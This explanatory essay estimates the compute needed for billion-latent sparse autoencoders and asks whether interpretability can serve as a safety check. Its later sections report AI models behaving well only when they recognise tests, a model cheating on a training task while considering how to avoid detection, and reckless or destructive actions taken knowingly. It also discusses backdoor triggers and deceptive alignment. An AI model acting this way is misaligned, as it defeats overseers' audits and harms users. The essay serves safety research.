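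In April 2024, Anthropic proposed attribution dictionary learning, which makes more ambitious use of the subject model's loss. The gradient of this loss shows how a small change in the activation vector would affect the prediction. The proposal adds two penalties to the usual SAE loss. One favors having only a few latents with a large effect on the prediction, and the other discourages the SAE from discarding anything that affects it. This might make rare features easier to learn, because they could strongly affect the prediction when they occur.

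The researchers thought this extra information should make dictionary learning much more efficient, but they published no measurement of a saving. In a brief test on a one-layer transformer, the latents looked about as good as ordinary ones. The team did not consider the test decisive and planned to return to the idea. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe has no gradient penalty. The method would also need more storage and compute to collect data, because each stored activation vector would need a gradient of the same size and the model would have to run backwards as well as forwards.

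### What a billion latents would cost with these savings

The table combines the measured savings for one layer of GPT-4, assuming they all carry over to a billion latents and multiply together. It also assumes ideal sparse kernels throughout, a tenfold saving from routing, a further 40% saving from a factorised encoder, and an eightfold reduction in the activations collected. It leaves out the hierarchical encoder, which saves compute in much the same way as routing. All figures are shares of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

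| | 590 billion training tokens | 2.5 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training an undivided SAE | 73% | 310% |
| Training with routing | 7% | 31% |
| Training with routing and a factorised encoder | 4% | 18% |
| Collecting activations without replay | 2% | 8% |
| Collecting activations with replay | 0.2% | 1% |

The total falls to about 5–20% of pretraining compute, or roughly $1–5 million at the rental price assumed earlier. Storage falls from 15–61 petabytes to 2–8 petabytes. A large company could afford this for one layer, but training would still take 55 to 230 times the compute that OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary would need with ideal sparse kernels. Separate dictionaries for 100 layers would take 4 to 18 times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

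These estimates are favourable. The routing saving comes from dictionaries about 5,000 times smaller, and the factorised encoder saving from dictionaries about 15,000 times smaller. If replay saved nothing, the total would rise only to between 6% and 27%, so the estimate depends mostly on routing. Memory use hardly falls, because the decoder still stores a full direction for each of the billion latents.

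### Constant savings and steeper curves

A tenfold saving in compute at every dictionary size doesn't change how compute scales with size. It makes a dictionary of a billion latents much more feasible but does little for one of a trillion. Under the more favourable data rule, training an undivided dictionary of a trillion latents would take 64,000 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Routing and a factorised encoder would reduce that to about 3,800 times.

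A saving changes the slope only if it grows with the dictionary. Routing could provide such a saving if the number of experts also grew. With M latents split among N experts, each token needs N + M/N scores, which is smallest when N is the square root of M. A trillion latents in a million experts would need only about 2 million scores per token, and training the SAE would take about 13% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Collecting the activations would take more compute than training the SAE, about 1.7 times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the parameters alone would fill 49 petabytes.

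Dividing the dictionary among experts would greatly reduce the compute needed to lower the error. With 128 active latents per token, halving the reducible error takes about 23 times as many latents, according to the joint law for GPT-4. If training data grows as the number of latents to the power 0.65, compute would have to rise about 180-fold for an undivided dictionary, but only about 37-fold with the ideal number of experts.

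Nobody has shown that routing works this way at scale. Mudide and colleagues tested up to 128 experts and found that Switch SAEs with more experts used compute more efficiently but needed more latents to reach the same error. The gap in error between Switch SAEs and ordinary SAEs of the same width shrank as both grew, which is encouraging. But this could mean only that the gap eventually closes, after which error would fall no faster in Switch SAEs than in ordinary ones.

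OpenAI's comparison of TopK with L1 penalties is still the clearest evidence of a steeper scaling curve, and the GPT-4 estimates already include that improvement. The published gains from factorised encoders, replay and short fine-tuning were all measured over narrow ranges of size, and none establishes a better exponent or a lower error floor for very large dictionaries.

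## What the estimates imply for interpretability research

The figures for dictionary size and cost suggest a pessimistic argument about interpretability as a way to make AI systems safe:

1. Interpretability can give assurance that a model is safe only if it provides a near-complete list of the model's features.
2. A near-complete list requires a dictionary of billions of latents or more.
3. Nobody could afford to build such a dictionary, or nobody could read it.
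4. Interpretability researchers should therefore change their programme.

All four steps can be disputed, but the first matters most because many uses of interpretability need only a small part of the list.

### Checking a model by listing its features

Before large dictionaries existed, researchers already hoped to list all of a model's features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, calls the ability to enumerate them all "a powerful primitive for making claims about model behavior". The team wanted to be able to say that a model will not do certain harmful things, and to catch "unknown unknowns", safety problems that nobody had thought to look for.

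Ordinary testing cannot support such claims. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains that machine learning usually measures average performance over some distribution of inputs, while a claim that a model will never lie concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the tests. If a model passes a million test prompts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar prompts is below about three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion requests. The tests give no bound on the failure rate for other kinds of prompts.

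A complete list of features could help because a model has far fewer features than possible combinations of them. A strange prompt might activate features in a combination that no test had produced, but each of those features would still be on the list. If researchers knew which features are involved in lying, they could monitor them on any prompt. Olah calls this a vague and highly speculative idea, and says the research direction behind it has a significant chance of not working.

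Even a complete list of features would not be enough. Templeton and colleagues distinguish knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, so a feature for deception is not evidence that a model deceives anyone. Harm could also come from a combination of features that are harmless separately, and a billion features form about 500 quadrillion pairs. Researchers would also have to understand how the model computes with its features, and OpenAI too says this work remains after an SAE has found them.

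Many practical uses need much less. An auditor may want to know why a model behaved oddly in one test. A developer may want to change a model's activations to steer its behaviour, or monitor the model for a few warning signs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in March 2025 that such goals do not necessarily require all of a model's true features. One of the goals they list is detecting deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

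One commenter on their post argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. The commenter attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to overseeing processes that are hard to isolate with data. For example, it may be hard to tell whether a model gives the answer it takes to be correct or the answer its user believes, because the two usually agree.

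Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has also moved away from the hope of understanding models completely. The notes to his July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin suggest that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, would be valuable alongside other techniques. That target is much easier to reach than a complete list. In the earlier illustration with a billion concepts, the 120 million most common account for 90% of occurrences. A dictionary of that size for one layer of GPT-4 could take as little as 2% of the model's pretraining compute, though in practice the dictionary would have to be larger.

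### A rare and dangerous concept

The missing 10% could include the most dangerous knowledge a model has. A laboratory technique for making a pathogen more harmful might appear only once in a billion tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then encounter it about 10,000 times and might well learn it. By the frequency rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including one for the technique. That is some 80 times as many as Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had.

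That dictionary did have a latent related to producing biological weapons, so it partly covered the general subject. A broad latent could flag a conversation for review without representing the technique itself. However, broad latents can be unreliable, as the one for brain science was in Anthropic's follow-up tests.

If the developers already know about the technique, they can look for it without a billion latents. They can add text about it to the SAE's training data, as Anthropic did for biological weapons. They can also train a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. A probe needs labelled examples that do and don't involve the technique, and people can write these even if the technique is rare in ordinary text.

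Templeton and colleagues suggest a goal between finding a single latent and listing every feature. They ask which features must be active, or inactive, for Claude to give advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If researchers could find them all, suppressing or activating them might give high assurance that the model would not give such advice. Finding them would require near-complete coverage of one subject, which a specialised dictionary might achieve with far fewer latents than a general one.

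None of these methods works for a danger that nobody has thought of, because nobody can choose text or write examples for it. In a July 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah compares dictionary learning to a telescope that has so far shown only the brightest stars. He writes that features rarer than some level may be effectively impossible to find without a breakthrough, but that they are less important because they are uncommon. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain typical behaviour, but a single use of a rare feature could matter a great deal for safety.

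Dishonest behaviour may be easier to detect than rare knowledge, because lies, secrets and betrayals are common in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and the model replied that it had. One of the latents active just before its answer represented internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set this latent to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and said it could not forget it. They had not predicted that such a latent would be relevant, and they found it in their smallest dictionary, which had a million latents. Some unanticipated problems may therefore be detectable through latents for common concepts.

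A larger dictionary might not reveal a problem that arises during fine-tuning. For example, a model could learn to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase that never occurs in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries without any of the chat-formatted data used to fine-tune Claude, so a feature that existed only in chats would have had no training examples. A larger dictionary trained on the same text would probably have missed it too.

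### Whether the list would be billions long, and who would read it

Both estimates of about a billion features, one from the frequency rule and one from Claude's knowledge of San Francisco, assume that a model has a separate feature for each rare thing. If it instead represents rare things by combining common features, the dictionary could be much smaller.

There may also be no definite list of features to complete. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that strong versions of the idea that models consist of features are probably false. The essay notes that the plan to enumerate features and check whether each is safe seems to depend on a strong version. If that version is false, a count of billions of features would reflect the method used to find them more than the model itself.

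A large dictionary could also miss features that do exist. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The result may not carry over to language models, whose true features nobody knows. But it is a reason to think it risky to assume that a dictionary with as many latents as a model has features would contain most of them.

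Whether anyone could afford such a dictionary depends on how many layers it has to cover. If the savings from routing and other methods carry over, a large developer could pay for a billion latents at one layer of GPT-4, but even then, separate dictionaries for every layer would take more compute than training the model.

The dictionary would also be hard to read. Olah's essay mentions the prospect of structure "buried in a mess of millions or billions of features", but he hopes that features form families. Earlier work had found neurons that seemed to represent a particular token in a particular language. With 10,000 words and 100 languages, a family of such features would have a million members, yet a person could understand it from a list of words and a list of languages. Olah also expects related features to have stronger connections in the model's weights, which could allow them to be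 grouped automatically.

Language models could do the reading instead, which would cost little compared with training. Olah thinks this may well be necessary but worries about using one AI system to judge the safety of another. The model that reads the list might be untrustworthy in the same way as the model being examined.

Even a trustworthy reader would need to be extremely accurate to turn a complete dictionary into a complete safety check. Suppose that 100 of a billion latents indicate danger, and the reader wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones and misses 1% of the dangerous ones. It would flag about a million harmless latents, which one person could review in about a year and a half of full-time work at ten seconds each. That is manageable, but if the misses are independent, the reader would have only a 37% chance of catching all 100 dangerous latents.

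Average interpretability scores can also be misleading. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most of a dictionary's latents respond to particular pairs of tokens, while a small group, equal in number to the width of the activation vector, does all the reconstruction. With a billion latents and the width of 12,288 assumed for GPT-4, that group would be about 0.001% of the dictionary. The average score over all latents would be excellent even if nobody could interpret any latent in the group. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires, which would expose the problem.

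### Keeping the goal and changing the algorithms

Templeton and colleagues accepted much of the pessimistic argument but called for better algorithms. They proposed reducing the compute SAEs need, which routing has since done for small dictionaries, and learning rare features from less data.

They argue for continuing partly because a dictionary can be used without knowing in advance what to look for. A probe requires choosing a target and collecting examples each time. They illustrate the danger of choosing wrongly with a small model that plays the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that the model would represent each square as black or white, but it actually represented whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. An unsupervised method would not have started from that assumption.

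Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that working out what models are thinking and how they operate seems "a task of overriding importance", and that opacity also makes it harder to judge whether an AI system is sentient. These are reasons to want a good understanding of models, but they do not show that dictionaries can provide it. In July 2024 Olah thought it very uncertain, though not totally impossible, that methods could be orders of magnitude more efficient.

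Better algorithms for finding features would solve only part of the problem. Templeton and colleagues list several other obstacles, including features spread across layers and features that attention heads share. They also worry about interference in the weights, where connections that serve one purpose create unwanted links between unrelated features. Someone who traces a computation through the weights could mistake such a link for part of the mechanism.

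Anthropic's later circuit tracing addresses how features interact, but only for individual prompts and with the dictionary's reconstruction error added back in. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's negative results, one researcher praised Anthropic for accepting in this work that people may need to adjust the latents by hand. On that reading, Anthropic had already stopped treating a dictionary as the true list of a model's parts.

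Anthropic has not abandoned SAEs either. In June 2026 it published work by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson on turn-averaged SAEs, which describes SAEs as a valuable tool.

### Google DeepMind's test of usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then tested whether SAEs helped with a task that could be defined without mentioning interpretability. Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests, some of which included jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's refusals). They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a classifier that used only a few meaningful latents seemed less likely to depend on accidental patterns in its training data.

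They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts and validated on 1,014 similar ones. Another 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from different datasets. To make the task harder, they also placed harmful-looking text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count its words. Two of the six jailbreaks and two of the four innocent requests appeared only among the unfamiliar prompts.

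An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Probes that combined about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

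The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations when tested on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost information that mattered for recognising harmful intent in new settings, and testing only on familiar prompts would have mostly missed the loss.

One possible explanation Smith and colleagues list is that the SAEs lacked some of the necessary directions, in which case a larger dictionary might have helped. But harmful intent may be too complicated to express with a few latents, or the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely. Accidental patterns could also have latents as clear as those for the real signal, so training a sparse probe would not favor the latents for the real signal.

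One of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that rarity was the main problem. They added prompts from the probing task to the SAEs' fine-tuning data, which should have made harmful intent more common there, and found no significant difference. The fine-tuning was short and the measurements were noisy, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from more latents. But harmful intent appears more often than once in a billion, so the frequency rule gives little reason to expect that it would need a billion latents.

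A commenter questioned whether the test was fair. A reconstruction contains less information than the activation vector, so a probe on SAE latents starts at a disadvantage. The model's concept of harmful intent might also differ slightly from the one in the datasets, in which case an SAE that correctly captured the model's concept would score badly. The commenter suggested predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a better test of whether SAEs explain models, though the original test is still a good measure of whether they help people detect harmful requests.

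Other comparisons mostly agree with Google DeepMind's. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, these probes rarely beat the alternatives, and did so mainly when many labels were wrong and perhaps when data was scarce. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative to compare them with. Anthropic, however, found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology when its classifier could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt.

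SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their own data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction also helped the ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also found such flaws with simpler methods.

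The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. It no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, and it speculated that the field had invested too much in them. But it did not call them useless, and Google has since published the Gemma Scope 2 suite.

### Choosing measurable tasks

In a later essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the same team sets out the approach it adopted instead. It recommends that researchers choose a task that gives objective feedback and represents progress towards safe advanced AI. They should start with simple methods, such as prompting or probing, and develop complicated ones only if these fail. The team would judge ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models by the same standard, rather than by how accurately they reconstruct activations.

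The essay's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic derived a vector for this evaluation awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the measured rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better.

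This is strong evidence that partial understanding can be useful on a frontier model. It also complicates an earlier result from Templeton and colleagues, who built vectors from the same few examples they had used to find latents. They could not interpret the vectors and usually could not steer the model with them, even when steering with the corresponding latents worked. Which method works better seems to depend on the model and the concept.

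In both studies, however, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits SAEs with unexpected discoveries, such as representations of whether a model knows facts about a person, but considers a purpose-built dataset more effective when there is a clear target.

A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects that researchers can almost never explain in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted the practical effects of their theories before developing them. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* answers this sort of concern by arguing that exploratory work can be valuable but needs a time limit and an eventual test. Researchers who expect advanced AI within a few years have more reason to accept those limits than those who expect to have decades.

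### Models that are sparse from the start

Another response is to change the model being studied. In November 2025, OpenAI presented a weight-sparse transformer, in which training forces most of the connections between units to be zero. Each unit is then connected to only a few others, which should make it easier to follow a computation without first training a dictionary. In earlier experiments by Bricken and colleagues, sparse activity alone was not enough to give each neuron a single meaning.

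Sparse models are less efficient than ordinary ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges some progress on inherently interpretable models but reports no sign that they will become efficient enough for frontier use. The dictionary estimates suggest a rough limit on how inefficient they could be. With all the savings considered earlier, training separate billion-latent dictionaries at 100 layers would take 4 to 18 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Including the ordinary model's own training brings the total to 5 to 19 times, so a sparse model with the same abilities would have to take less than that to save compute.

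That comparison leaves out the cost of running the model. A company can run a dictionary on just the conversations it wants to study, while a less efficient model would cost more on every request. A small sparse model might still help researchers learn how transformers do particular tasks, but what they learn would provide assurance about a frontier model only if the larger model worked the same way.

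### Probes and written descriptions

Google DeepMind's results make probes attractive for monitoring. A linear probe on one layer of GPT-4 would need about 12,000 weights at the width assumed earlier, and would add almost nothing to the compute needed to run the model. But an accurate probe doesn't necessarily show what the model represents. Olah gives the example of an image model in which one layer detects dog snouts, fur and eyes, and a later layer combines them into a dog's head. A probe on the earlier layer can recognise dogs very well, even though that layer has no feature for a dog's head. A probe for deception might similarly rely on a mixture of signs that usually accompany deception.

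A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, passes the activation vector through a written explanation instead of a set of SAE latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train language models to describe activations in ordinary language.

A method that describes activations in sentences has no fixed dictionary to enlarge. A sentence can describe a particular coffee shop or laboratory technique without a latent reserved for it, because words can be combined to describe far more things than there are words. But the describing model may fail to recognise a rare concept in the activation vector. The method also produces descriptions of particular activations rather than a list researchers could check, so they give up on listing everything the model might represent.

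If the describing model is as large as the subject model and writes 100 tokens for each activation vector, describing one vector takes about 100 times as much compute as processing one token normally. By the earlier estimate, running a billion-latent dictionary on one layer of GPT-4 would take about 37 times as much compute as normal processing. Both methods would suit selected cases better than continuous monitoring of all traffic.

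In an automated test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents given these descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an independent blog post about the method, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer, so it advises checking repeated themes by other means. The post also warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions could teach it to satisfy the reader, making the method less useful for audits.

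### Tools used on frontier models in 2026

Anthropic used both dictionaries and written descriptions to study Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (April 2026) describes as the company's most capable model to date. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online summary of that card, describes an SAE trained on activations about two-thirds of the way through the layers of a version from the post-training stage. Anthropic found the latents that mattered for a behaviour by measuring how small changes in them would affect the output. Examples include latents for strategic manipulation, security bypasses, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing.

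Anthropic also used latents to monitor the model during training. According to *Section 4b* of the same summary, an automated system periodically sampled post-training transcripts and checked latents for concepts such as deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how developers score its work. This monitoring needs reliable latents for a modest number of chosen concepts. Published figures for the dictionary's size are hard to find, but the task doesn't require billions of latents.

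Another page of the summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*, reports that in about 29% of behavioural audits, white-box analysis, which examines a model's internal activity, found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a corresponding figure, from natural language autoencoders, of 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figures concern different tasks, so their similarity does not confirm either one. Both are evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out something relevant to an audit.

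Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives two more examples. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. Researchers could check the descriptions against the data in the second case, but it is harder to check what a model was thinking when it cheated.

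The system card for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports a similar finding on another kind of misconduct. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. The card also reports that the model is sometimes aware of being evaluated without saying so. These findings, which Anthropic uses alongside behavioural tests, concern specific problems rather than a complete inventory of the model.

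### Whether the estimates changed anyone's course

Templeton and colleagues come closest to giving the scaling estimates as a reason for change, but they wanted to continue the search for more features with different algorithms. OpenAI wrote that billions or trillions of latents would be challenging even with its improved methods, but in the same post it hoped that interpretability would one day provide strong assurances about how powerful models behave.

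Google DeepMind changed its goals more clearly, and mainly for other reasons. Smith and colleagues cite poor results on practical tasks, the strength of simple probes, and flaws in the latents themselves, such as weak activations that make no sense and general latents that fail to fire on some relevant cases. They do not cite the number of latents a complete dictionary would need, although they were concerned about cost and asked whether someone could train acceptable SAEs much more cheaply. They said their probing results alone would not have made them change direction, but similar failures in other groups' work on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models helped persuade them.

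*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds a reason related to scaling. It describes the approximation error of dictionary learning as significant, with "no signs of going away". This is an observation about existing dictionaries, not a forecast about billions of latents. The team says it never knew what level of error would be good enough, so it could not tell from lower error whether SAEs were becoming more useful. Newer models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, including scheming and awareness of being tested.

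A free dictionary with a billion latents would have removed the objection about cost but few of the others. It might have had latents for rarer concepts and preserved more of the information that the probes needed. But its latents could still have fired unreliably, and Smith and colleagues would still have had to show that it worked better than a probe. They say they could return to SAEs if there were significant progress on the method's core problems, or a particularly important and tractable question to use it on.
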